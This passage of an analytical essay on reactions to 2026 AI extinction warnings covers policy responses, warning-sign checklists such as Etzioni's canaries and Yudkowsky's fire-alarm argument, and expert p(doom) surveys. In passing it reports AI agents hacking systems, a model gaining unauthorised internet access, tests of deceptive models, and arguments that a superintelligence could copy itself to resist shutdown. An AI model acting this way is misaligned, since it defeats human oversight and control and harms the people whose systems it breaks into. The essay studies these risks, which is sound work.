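Politicians reacted within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Senator Bernie Sanders invited other senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers" the following week. His proposed ban on superintelligence may not have been a reaction to Coxon, because Lichtenberg wrote only two days after the resignation that Sanders "has been working" on legislation. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked for mandatory safeguards and testing (Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026)).

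On 12 September, news broke that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written an essay calling on America's leading AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed it. Coxon's post may have hastened the essay without supplying the idea, since Anthropic had asked in June for a coordinated way to pause and Amodei had signed the employees' letter in July. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying it would give China an advantage.

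Seventeen days later Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. SB 53 does not require outside audits, so this commitment goes beyond that law if the companies follow through. But the commitments Reuters described don't slow development, and they are a modest response to a claim that everyone may die.

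The accord's title can also mislead anyone who tracks frames by counting words. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in November, and an executive order signed the same day as the accord told federal agencies to use it. The phrase will now appear in documents about chatbots and tax software, whether or not officials believe AI could cause extinction.

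In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". Timnit Gebru had made the same charge in October from the opposite political direction.

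The details of the plan give the charge mixed support. The rules would bind Anthropic and let officials stop its most valuable work, which is more than a company would need to offer just for appearances. But delaying every leading company would also protect whichever was ahead when the delay began. No one could properly judge the charge until Amodei's plan became a bill that specified who must comply and what it would cost them.

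Democrats won both houses of Congress that month. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, noted that candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, chiefly on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The news site Transformer wrote that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It still thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would have to sign it. Two months after the 100 million views, candidates were mostly talking about the same everyday matters as before, as the theory of psychological barriers would predict. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he worried mainly about losing his job to self-driving lorries. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, and said there was nothing he could do about it.

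### What the warning can explain

Coxon's post came in the middle of a crowded few weeks, and several other events could have affected the same polls and politicians.

- **AI's mathematical results.** On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science. Coxon had written that AI would soon "revolutionize any field overnight", and here was an example.
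- **Agents hacking systems.** The disclosures began in July and continued into September. Quinnipiac introduced its results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", without naming Coxon.
- **OpenAI's pause.** The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This can't have influenced the Politico poll, which ended on 15 September, but it overlapped with AP-NORC's.
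- **Data centres and jobs.** These had been making AI unpopular for months. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had cooled towards AI after two years of improving attitudes. The share who told Rutgers they were angry about it rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. By June, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier (TechSpot's *Pew survey*). Among young adults, too, concern had kept climbing, as McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported three weeks before the resignation.

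The warning prompted some of the immediate reactions. Cruz and the British politicians responded within two days to the subject the post raised, and no earlier resignation had produced a similar response. The warning also brought the views of Anthropic's own researchers to people who had not known that such views were common in the industry. The evidence for wider effects is weak. The accord, Amodei's plan and the election results all have causes that go back to the summer or earlier, and no published poll isolates a change in concern about extinction between August and late September.

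Even better polls could not separate the effects of the resignation and the mathematical result by date alone, because both happened on the same day. The most useful data would come from a panel that had answered YouGov's extinction question in August and again in mid-September. Researchers could then ask which events each person had heard about, and compare changes among people who knew only of Coxon with changes among people who knew only of the mathematics, the hacking or a local data centre. Because people choose what they read, the August answers would be needed to check whether those who noticed Coxon were already more worried.

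An experiment could remove that problem by randomly assigning people to see the post, the news of the proof, a report of the hacking, or nothing. It could also test the accusation of marketing by having one version of the post mention the shares Coxon gave up and another mention the OpenAI shares he kept. The experiment would work best in a country where few people had already heard the news.

It would also help to ask about other worries, such as jobs and electricity bills. If those stayed flat while worry about extinction rose, general dislike of the industry would be a poor explanation for the rise. Quinnipiac's steady figure on everyday harm provides half of that comparison. Any rise might also fade, as the effects in Battiston and colleagues' experiment did, so the September questions would be worth repeating in December.

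Evidence about the political response would have to come from documents. Drafts of the accord written before 8 September would show whether the companies and the White House had already agreed on outside auditors. If they had, Coxon's resignation may have changed little beyond the date of the signing.

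## Checklists and warning signs proposed for judging AI risk

Few readers of Coxon's post could check its argument themselves. Researchers have written checklists to help readers judge such claims. They have also proposed warning signs, events that would later show whether the danger was getting closer.

### A review of 81 papers

One detailed checklist comes from Bareis and colleagues, the critics who argue that the narrative of catastrophic AI is already shaping policy. They wrote it after reviewing academic papers to find out what writers assume when they describe AI escaping human control.

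On 27 September 2024, they searched two academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for AI together with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". They found 233 results, 45 of them duplicates. They chose 110 of the other 188 to read in full, then dropped 29 that did not meet their criteria. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the remaining 81 papers.

Many of the papers present humans and machines as rivals, and treat a computer's victory at chess or Go as a step towards general intelligence. Many also link the loss of control to AI becoming conscious, sentient or self-aware, usually without explaining how that would happen. Calculations of when AI will reach a given level, or how probable a catastrophe is, are "very widespread". Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, electricity, money and politics that AI depends on. One exception is by the philosopher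 David Thorstad, who argues that physical limits on chips and falling research productivity make runaway growth in AI's abilities implausible.

These are useful criticisms, but Bareis and colleagues give no counts, so "a considerable proportion" could mean 20 papers or 50. They also left out books, blogs and other work outside the two databases, where much of the debate takes place. They acknowledge that critics of existential risk seem to publish elsewhere, but many people who warn about it do too, including Bostrom in *Superintelligence*. The search also came before the tests of deceptive models that California legislators cited in 2025, and before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026, so people writing in 2023 had to speculate about behaviour that later writers could observe.

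Bareis and colleagues conclude that these scenarios are "wishful worries", problems that would be nicer to have than the real ones, rather than plausible futures that policymakers must prioritise. That goes beyond their evidence, because poor arguments in 81 papers are a reason to distrust those papers but don't show that their conclusions are false.

### Applying the checklist

The questions fall into five groups and can be put to people who dismiss the danger as well as those who warn of it. In April 2024 Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". She also did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone (Swoboda and colleagues quote the interview). The table compares her remarks with the Center for AI Safety's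 one-sentence statement on extinction from 2023.

| Group and main questions | What the answers test | The 2023 sentence | Mitchell's denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI: does the case rest on games or benchmarks, or treat machines like people? Which metaphors does it use? | The claim, except for the metaphors | Does not define AI | Expects a machine to share human morals |
| Speculative criteria: does the danger depend on consciousness, or on AI as general as a human mind? What would prove that such AI had arrived? | The claim | Mentions neither | Supposes a superintelligence without defining it |
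| Calculations: does the speaker assume steady, exponential or uncertain growth, or present the risk as calculable? How dramatic is the tone? | The claim and the tone | No number, but a comparison with nuclear war | "Very unlikely", with no calculation |
| Social and material conditions: does the speaker consider resources, ownership and regulation? | The claim | No | No |
| Interests: does the speaker gain from attention to AI? | The speaker | Yes for company leaders, less clearly for academics | No obvious gain |

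The 2023 sentence does better than Mitchell's denial, mainly because it contains so little. Bareis and colleagues object that many of the warnings attribute human qualities to machines, and the reason Mitchell gave is open to the same objection. She may still be right, and nobody should expect a full argument in an interview. But readers who penalise a weak reason more than a missing one will reward vagueness. They can avoid this by counting unanswered questions against a claim, but then the 2023 sentence does badly too.

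The most useful questions are about growth, resources and proof. If a catastrophe requires AI's abilities to keep doubling for ten years, and there won't be enough chips or electricity for that, there is strong reason to doubt the claim, whoever makes it. Questions about metaphor and tone can't test a claim in this way. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, once compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison is dismissive, but its tone doesn't show whether Ng was right.

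The question about interests is also one-sided, because it covers only people who gain by drawing attention to AI. A company can gain by playing down the danger. In 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, expressed scepticism about speculative, futuristic predictions, and lighter rules would have suited Meta. A fairer question would be whether the speaker gains from being believed.

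### Possible or likely

None of the questions separates the claim that a catastrophe is possible from the claim that it is likely. The closest ones are about calculation, and they make giving a number look suspect. Someone who puts the risk at 5% can be accused of false precision, while someone who says only that AI "could" kill everyone avoids that charge by not saying how likely it is.

AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list of arguments for the danger, with counterarguments, on which readers could vote, has the same gap. One reader commented on the page that the list did not distinguish "possible" from "likely", and that the difference was hugely important. A credible but unlikely threat might be worth working hard on, whereas a near certainty would call for drastic measures soon.

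The list does at least break its arguments into steps, so a reader can more easily judge whether each step *may* happen or *probably will*. In the first argument, people build AI systems that pursue goals, fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and make the systems capable enough to take control. If people can show only that each step may happen, the argument establishes only a possibility.

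Both lists also lack a check on which outcome the speaker has in mind. Swoboda and colleagues found that people on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. Someone who says a catastrophe is likely may therefore mean a cyberattack that kills thousands, while the audience thinks they mean extinction.

### Etzioni's canaries

Another question missing from the checklist is what would change the speaker's mind. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then led the Allen Institute for AI, tried to answer it in *MIT Technology Review* in 2020. A critic reprinted his whole article, interspersed with objections, in *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about…”*. Etzioni's argument has five parts:

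1. People can speculate endlessly about superintelligence, so it is better to look for observable signs that it is near.
2. Certain fundamental new abilities will appear before human-level AI does. Etzioni called them canaries, after the birds that miners carried to warn them of poisonous gas.
3. None of these abilities had appeared by 2020.
4. When one does, there will be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide which lines AI must not cross.
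5. Until then, talk of extinction distracts from existing issues such as employment and discrimination in credit scoring.

Etzioni also rejected the argument that a tiny chance of an enormous loss is reason enough to prepare. He compared it to Pascal's wager, which holds that the risk of hell makes it prudent to believe in God. His critic replied that the chance was not tiny, and that people wear seat belts to protect themselves from less likely dangers.

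The third part was reasonable when Etzioni wrote it. In October 2020, after the release of GPT-3, he said in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020) that the warning signs he called canaries had not yet appeared. Since then, some have appeared or come close.

| Sign | What Etzioni required | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines formulating their own learning problems | Choosing what to learn, labelling the data and setting the objective | Partly met |
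| Self-driving cars | Human-level driving, not just a limited service | Large limited services, so arguable |
| AI doctors | A human doctor's abilities across a wide range of tasks and unexpected situations | Partly met |
| Limited Turing tests | A substantive conversation on a rich topic | Met |

The conversation sign is the clearest. Etzioni told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large and asked what to do, but Alexa could not answer. Such sentences, called Winograd schemas, test whether a system can work out what a word such as "it" refers to. Today's leading chatbots handle them easily and can discuss almost any subject at length. Etzioni also described a stricter test to Stanford HAI, in which a program would first have to do well on the full SAT, the American college entrance exam, including essays. Chatbots can now do that too.

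Self-driving cars have advanced considerably but have not clearly met his standard. In *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, Compton (2026) reported in September that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was operating in 14 cities. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day, according to state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. In October it opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026).

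But Etzioni expected limited services to come first, and wrote that this canary would fall only when cars could drive as well as people. Waymo still expands area by area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*), whereas a person who can drive in San Diego can also drive in an unfamiliar town. The number of rides shows that the cars can handle a lot of traffic, but only comparing their crash rates with those of human drivers on similar roads could show whether they drive as well as people.

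Etzioni thought the first sign, machines formulating their own learning problems, was probably the most interesting. He said that calling a program's work "machine learning" was like saying that baby penguins fish, when their parents catch the fish, chew it and feed it to them. Human engineers did the same for AI by choosing the problem and preparing the data. Language models now do much of that preparation, including labeling data and grading other models' answers, and Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. But a researcher who tells a model what to investigate has still chosen the problem. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 also said only that AI research might soon be automated.

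AI doctors are the hardest sign to score. The AI doctor Etzioni describes would interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues. Chatbots can hold these conversations, which no system could in 2020, but doing so reliably with any patient is a much higher standard. A medical licence would be a poor test of this reliability, because the law could bar a capable system or allow an inadequate one.

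### Whether a sign leaves time to act

The promise of "ample time" holds only if there is a gap between the sign and human-level AI and people use it. The conversation sign allows a partial check. ChatGPT appeared less than three years after Etzioni's article, and four more years have passed since, so there was a gap.

Etzioni said there would be "ample" time for the work he described, but people have not finished it. The shutdown requirement in California's SB 1047 never became law, and Hubinger said in September 2026 that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence. The time Etzioni allowed may not have run out, but he never said how long it was, so nobody can tell how much is left.

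Etzioni's critic compared the argument to refusing to fund disease control until a local epidemic breaks out. Preparing for human-level AI might take many years, so even a perfectly reliable sign could be useless if it came only two years ahead. A forum post, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, points out in his favour that anyone who puts fully self-driving cars and AI doctors into use must already have solved smaller safety problems, so some precautions would arrive with the signs. Those solutions may not work for more capable systems, though. A self-driving taxi that can't handle a situation can pull over and wait for help, but that approach wouldn't control software that can copy itself.

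Swoboda and colleagues examined a related argument, that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it can stop a dangerous AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, gave a simple version in 2016 when he suggested that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could back itself up, or embed itself so deeply in power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos. Their answer is partly true by definition, because they define a superintelligence as better than people at planning and manipulation.

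They object more convincingly to relying on earlier checkpoints, which would work only if people recognised the danger before anyone built such a system and rival developers all held back. New abilities have often surprised developers, and no leading company joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows that a company can react to a warning sign, but it lasted eleven days and did not bind competitors.

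### The missing fire alarm

Three years before Etzioni's article, Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no sign would settle whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough, and a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argues that people are afraid of looking foolish. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, but everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment.

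He argued that nothing will play this role for AGI, because people can always dispute what an achievement means. Some had expected a computer would need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they mostly learned that chess was easier than they had thought. This should keep happening, because the first impressive feats machines manage will tend to be those whose difficulty people overestimated.

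Experts may not see a breakthrough coming. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers achieved powered flight, Wilbur told his brother that it was fifty years away. At a conference where most of a panel of AI experts agreed that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked the panel to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, they gave two tentative answers. One was a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, on which the best systems then scored 50% to 60%. A breakthrough on the schemas followed within months, though the new score was still below 80%.

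Yudkowsky predicted that when AGI was almost complete, heads of research groups would still be writing articles that dismissed the danger and called biased loan decisions the real concern. Etzioni's article, in which he worries about credit scoring, closely fits this description. But similar articles already existed in 2017, so this was not a difficult prediction.

His main claim has held up, since people disagreed about what ChatGPT meant and now disagree about what the hacking incidents of 2026 meant. But he overestimated how much embarrassment would keep people from speaking or acting. Since 2023, hundreds of researchers and the heads of leading AI companies have said publicly that AI could cause extinction, and legislators have acted on evidence that other people still dispute. His history is also selective. He admits that experts also said "fifty years" when a technology really was fifty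 years away. His argument shows that warning signs are unlikely to produce a consensus, but a sign can still be good evidence, and a parliament needs only a majority to act on it.

Harmful events may persuade more people than feats of intelligence do, but they can warn others only after someone has been hurt or hacked. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an unsigned web page, calls such an event a warning shot and gives the example of an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. It lists chess, Go, the Turing test and driving as proposed alarms that passed without most people thinking AGI was imminent. By contrast, the hacking of Hugging Face horrified many participants in Engagious' focus groups, and state legislators cited similar incidents when they called for a slower pace.

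### Choosing signs systematically

Etzioni picked his canaries by personal judgement. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a method for finding them. Researchers interview experts to identify milestones on the way to a given event. The experts then draw a causal map, with an arrow from each milestone to any others it would make easier to reach. A milestone becomes a canary if many arrows lead out of it, or if progress has to pass through it.

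Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate this with voter manipulation. Researchers would first ask people who run online political campaigns what holds them back. They might answer that voters stop replying when they realise they are talking to a bot. Specialists in language technology, language development and evolutionary biology would then list the abilities that a more convincing bot needs and map how these depend on each other. If many of them depended on sentiment analysis, the ability to recognise feelings and opinions in text, regulators could monitor research on it.

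The method has two advantages over a list like Etzioni's. People answer only questions within their expertise, so a campaign manager can describe campaigning without having to predict the future of AI. A sceptic can also challenge a particular arrow instead of rejecting the whole forecast.

But the method has had little testing. Cremer and Whittlestone tried part of it on AI that performs like an average adult on economically useful tasks, using interviews with 25 experts in fields such as computer science and neuroscience. They drew the map themselves and call it "far from definitive". They also admit that the method assumes some delay between a canary and what follows, although some abilities might lead to very rapid progress. One risk is that a good map of the abilities AI still lacks would help people build them.

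The voter example has since become less hypothetical, because bots can now hold a convincing conversation. The closest evidence on the effects comes from deepfakes, which are fake media made by AI. Etzioni ran a non-profit that helped newsrooms detect deepfakes before the 2024 elections. In 2026 he said they had not significantly changed the outcomes, according to GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom*. He expects worse in future, with thousands of AI agents flooding local races with fake media. An ability can evidently arrive years before the harm people expect from it, so a map of abilities also needs to cover who would use them and what would stop them.

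### How people use warning signs

Etzioni used his canaries to postpone concern. He said Ng's remark about Mars would be "entirely correct" until the canaries started dying. Postponement can be sensible, since money and attention are limited and some safety work is easier once engineers know what kind of system they are dealing with. But it can also go on indefinitely. Yudkowsky recalled that people who planned to donate to his research institute "next year" quite often said the same thing a year later. He thinks anyone who wants to wait should have a schedule that lists the work to be done, when it must begin and how long it will take.

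Wood (2023), in *Agreement on AGI canary signals?*, argued that naming a canary, or warning sign, in advance helps to make a view falsifiable, because it amounts to saying "I don't expect this to happen, but if it does, I'll need to rethink." He asked survey participants what would show that an AI was about to move catastrophically beyond human control. He also considered asking what should make people lower their estimate of the risk. The second question matters just as much, because signs of danger alone give people no way to become less worried.

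Many of the warning signs participants suggested to Wood were too loosely worded for anyone to learn much from their appearance. They included behaviour that nobody had planned, behaviour that nobody could explain, and "hallucinating", chatbots' tendency to make things up. One reader remarked that almost everything on the list had already happened. By these standards, AI was about to escape control in June 2023, a conclusion few people would accept.

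People often redefine a warning sign after it arrives. One of Wood's participants observed that protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape, counted as a great milestone for AI until large parts of it were solved. Another no longer thought the Turing test was a good canary. At an event in 2026, Etzioni said AI systems were "still tools" and "artificial reliability" was some way off. Reliability was not one of his canaries in 2020, though he mentioned then that AI could fail catastrophically in unusual situations. GeekWire's report of the event does not mention the canaries, so it is unclear whether he thinks any have fallen.

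It can be reasonable to redefine a warning sign after AI meets it. Chess turned out to need less general intelligence than people had supposed, so it made sense to stop treating it as an alarm. The revision is honest if the person explains what the achievement taught them and names a new sign that would change their mind. Someone who only ever concludes that the latest achievement doesn't count is making excuses. People who fear AI can make a similar mistake by treating each new product as proof of what they already believed.

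Precise wording makes a warning sign harder to explain away. Etzioni's warning sign about self-driving cars could become a prediction that, before 2030, no company will run driverless taxis in every American state with fewer injuries per mile than human drivers on the same roads. Government crash statistics could settle it. He would also have to say what he would support if the prediction failed, such as a legal duty to prove that advanced AI systems can be shut down. Otherwise, a sceptic could accept that the warning sign had appeared without changing their position on policy.

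## Probabilities of catastrophe: expert estimates and the Compton constant

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Such an estimate can be as badly worded as a warning sign, even though a percentage looks more exact. Journalists began explaining p(doom) to general readers after Anthropic's researchers spoke out in September 2026, as Scribner did in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

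### One belief, several figures

A p(doom), or estimated probability of catastrophe from AI, is a degree of belief rather than a measured frequency. A weather forecaster's probabilities can be checked by counting rainy days. If the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about 30 of them. Nobody can check a p(doom) in this way.

A probability of catastrophe also means little until the speaker has named the event, the period and any conditions. Suppose Ana and Ben both think there is a 50% chance that someone builds a superintelligence this century, a 20% chance that people permanently lose control of it if it is built, and a 50% chance that everyone dies if they do. Ana counts losing control as a catastrophe, so when asked how likely a catastrophe is if superintelligence arrives, she answers 20%. When asked how likely AI is to cause extinction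 this century, Ben answers 5% (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5). Ana's answer is four times as high as Ben's, even though all their underlying estimates are the same.

The period an estimate covers matters as much as the event it describes. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance of extinction within ten years would imply a chance of about 54% by 2100. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is therefore a much stronger claim than an estimate of 10% for the century.

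People often drop these details when they repeat the figures. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's words "within the next decade" and then gives the deadline as 2030. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 treaty proposal, cites Bengio and Amodei in its argument for avoiding extinction, but neither man mentioned extinction in the words quoted. Bengio gave a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Amodei gave a 10–25% chance that something goes badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization".

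The conditions attached to an estimate can change the figure even more. Klainerman (2026) reports in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams thinks governments will probably act, his overall estimate could be lower than Irving's.

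Differences in wording don't explain all of the disagreement among experts. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, considers it effectively zero. To explain such gaps, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that many knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. This lack of knowledge may make them less concerned than they should be. But people who already fear AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, so the survey can't show that such reading would change the minds of less worried experts.

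### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They gave each respondent one of three questions, chosen at random, about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They also asked everyone to imagine machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad.

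| Event | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

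These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the third row should not be higher than the first. The gap between their means is unlikely to be due to chance. YouGov found a similar pattern among the public, who worried more about nuclear extinction than about extinction in general. The fourth row covers a wider range of outcomes than the first and assumes very powerful machines, yet its mean is much lower. Having to divide 100% among the outcomes may have reminded people how many others were possible.

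A five-point difference between two such surveys therefore means little. A more robust finding is that, across the questions, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The 5% was a median, and researchers disagreed widely: the middle 90% of answers to the first question ranged from 0% to 70%. The figure also covered "extinction or disempowerment", not extinction alone. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and that it may be a small part.

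Only 15% of the researchers invited responded, and critics also suspect that those worried about AI were more likely to do so. However, the invitation did not mention risk, and the median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Researchers who were already worried are therefore unlikely to account for the result, though people can decline a survey for many reasons other than a lack of worry.

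The more serious problem is that AI researchers are not good at forecasting AI. Grace and colleagues' respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 (with 50% probability) but to be able to do every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is a collection of tasks. They also thought it would take about 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's agents solved one in less than three years. Researchers therefore underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics, but this doesn't show whether their estimates of extinction were too low or too high.

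Newer surveys are hard to compare with this one. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results of the 2024 survey were "coming soon". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median in the 40–60% range from a Harvard audience, polled before the event on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. But the respondents had chosen to attend an event on existential risk, and the organisers had added the condition that AI development would be "unimpeded".

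*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to name the three kinds of harm from AI that concerned them most for 2025–2030. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 27%. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them more optimistic. Opinion may well have shifted between these two surveys, but they asked different questions.

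Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models AI Impacts' general question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave somewhat higher figures.

The models' agreement is not evidence that 10% is right. Kauk points out that they probably learned from the same published polls, and that companies may have trained them to give moderate answers. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Someone who asks several chatbots may therefore get answers based on the same surveys.

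### Specialists against skilled forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether argument would bring people's estimates closer together. The tournament covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, as described in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The 169 participants included specialists in these dangers and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The institute rewarded participants for persuading one another.

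After months of debate, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. The AI specialists' median was 3%, about eight times as high. Neither group had persuaded the other to change its estimates much, although the groups had exchanged thousands of forecasts and millions of words.

There are reasons to discount both groups' estimates. People who believe AI could end humanity are more likely to become specialists in that danger, so some of the specialists' concern came before their expertise. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Assuming that the world will mostly stay as it is can work very well for those questions, but it would produce poor forecasts if AI brought a sudden change.

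Results so far suggest that the superforecasters were too cautious about AI's progress. According to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki's page *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, they gave a 2.3% chance to AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did win one by then. A more worried group has since forecast more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which three-quarters of the participants gave a chance above 10% that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes. Their median forecasts for tests of AI's research skills were mostly accurate. This is a reason to give their views on the pace of AI more weight, but a weaker reason to trust their views on extinction, because someone can correctly predict how capable AI will become and still be wrong about whether people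 can control it.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the institute's successor to the tournament, tracks expectations over time. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), its median expert thought AI's effects by 2040 would be comparable to those of a "technology of the century".

LEAP also shows how a forecast can change meaning between the questionnaire and the report. The institute asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. Their average answer was 23%, which the report first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert could be certain that progress will be slower and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

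### Percentages and "1 in X"

In a Forecasting Research Institute survey of the public, 912 college graduates gave a median estimate of 5%, or 1 in 20, for the chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100 from any cause. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the institute gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues note that estimates for extinction caused by AI also fell by a factor of nearly a million.

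The usual explanation is that percentages make people think of whole numbers between 0 and 100. A person who considers extinction very unlikely writes 1% or 5%, without noticing that 1% is 3,000 times the chance of dying from lightning in the example. But the follow-up introduced both the "1 in X" format and the lightning example, which could have pulled answers down just as the percentage scale may have pushed them up. The result therefore doesn't show the effect of the format alone. It also doesn't show that people really believe the chance is 1 in 15 million, since most of them probably had no settled estimate before the institute asked.

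AI Impacts doubts that the effect undermines its survey. Grace's best argument is that a researcher who believed the risk was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, which can hardly stand for a tiny probability. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures, although they had presumably seen other examples of rare events. Grace adds that she knows of only one time anyone has observed the effect.

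These are good reasons to think that AI researchers' estimates would not drop from 5% to 1 in 15 million. But they don't rule out a smaller drop, such as to 1% or 0.5%, which would still matter a great deal to anyone who uses the figure. An experiment could settle this cheaply by randomly assigning researchers to one format or the other, with or without the lightning example.

### Multiplying the ways to survive

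A person asked for a p(doom) can guess the total at once or build it from parts. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, do the latter. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

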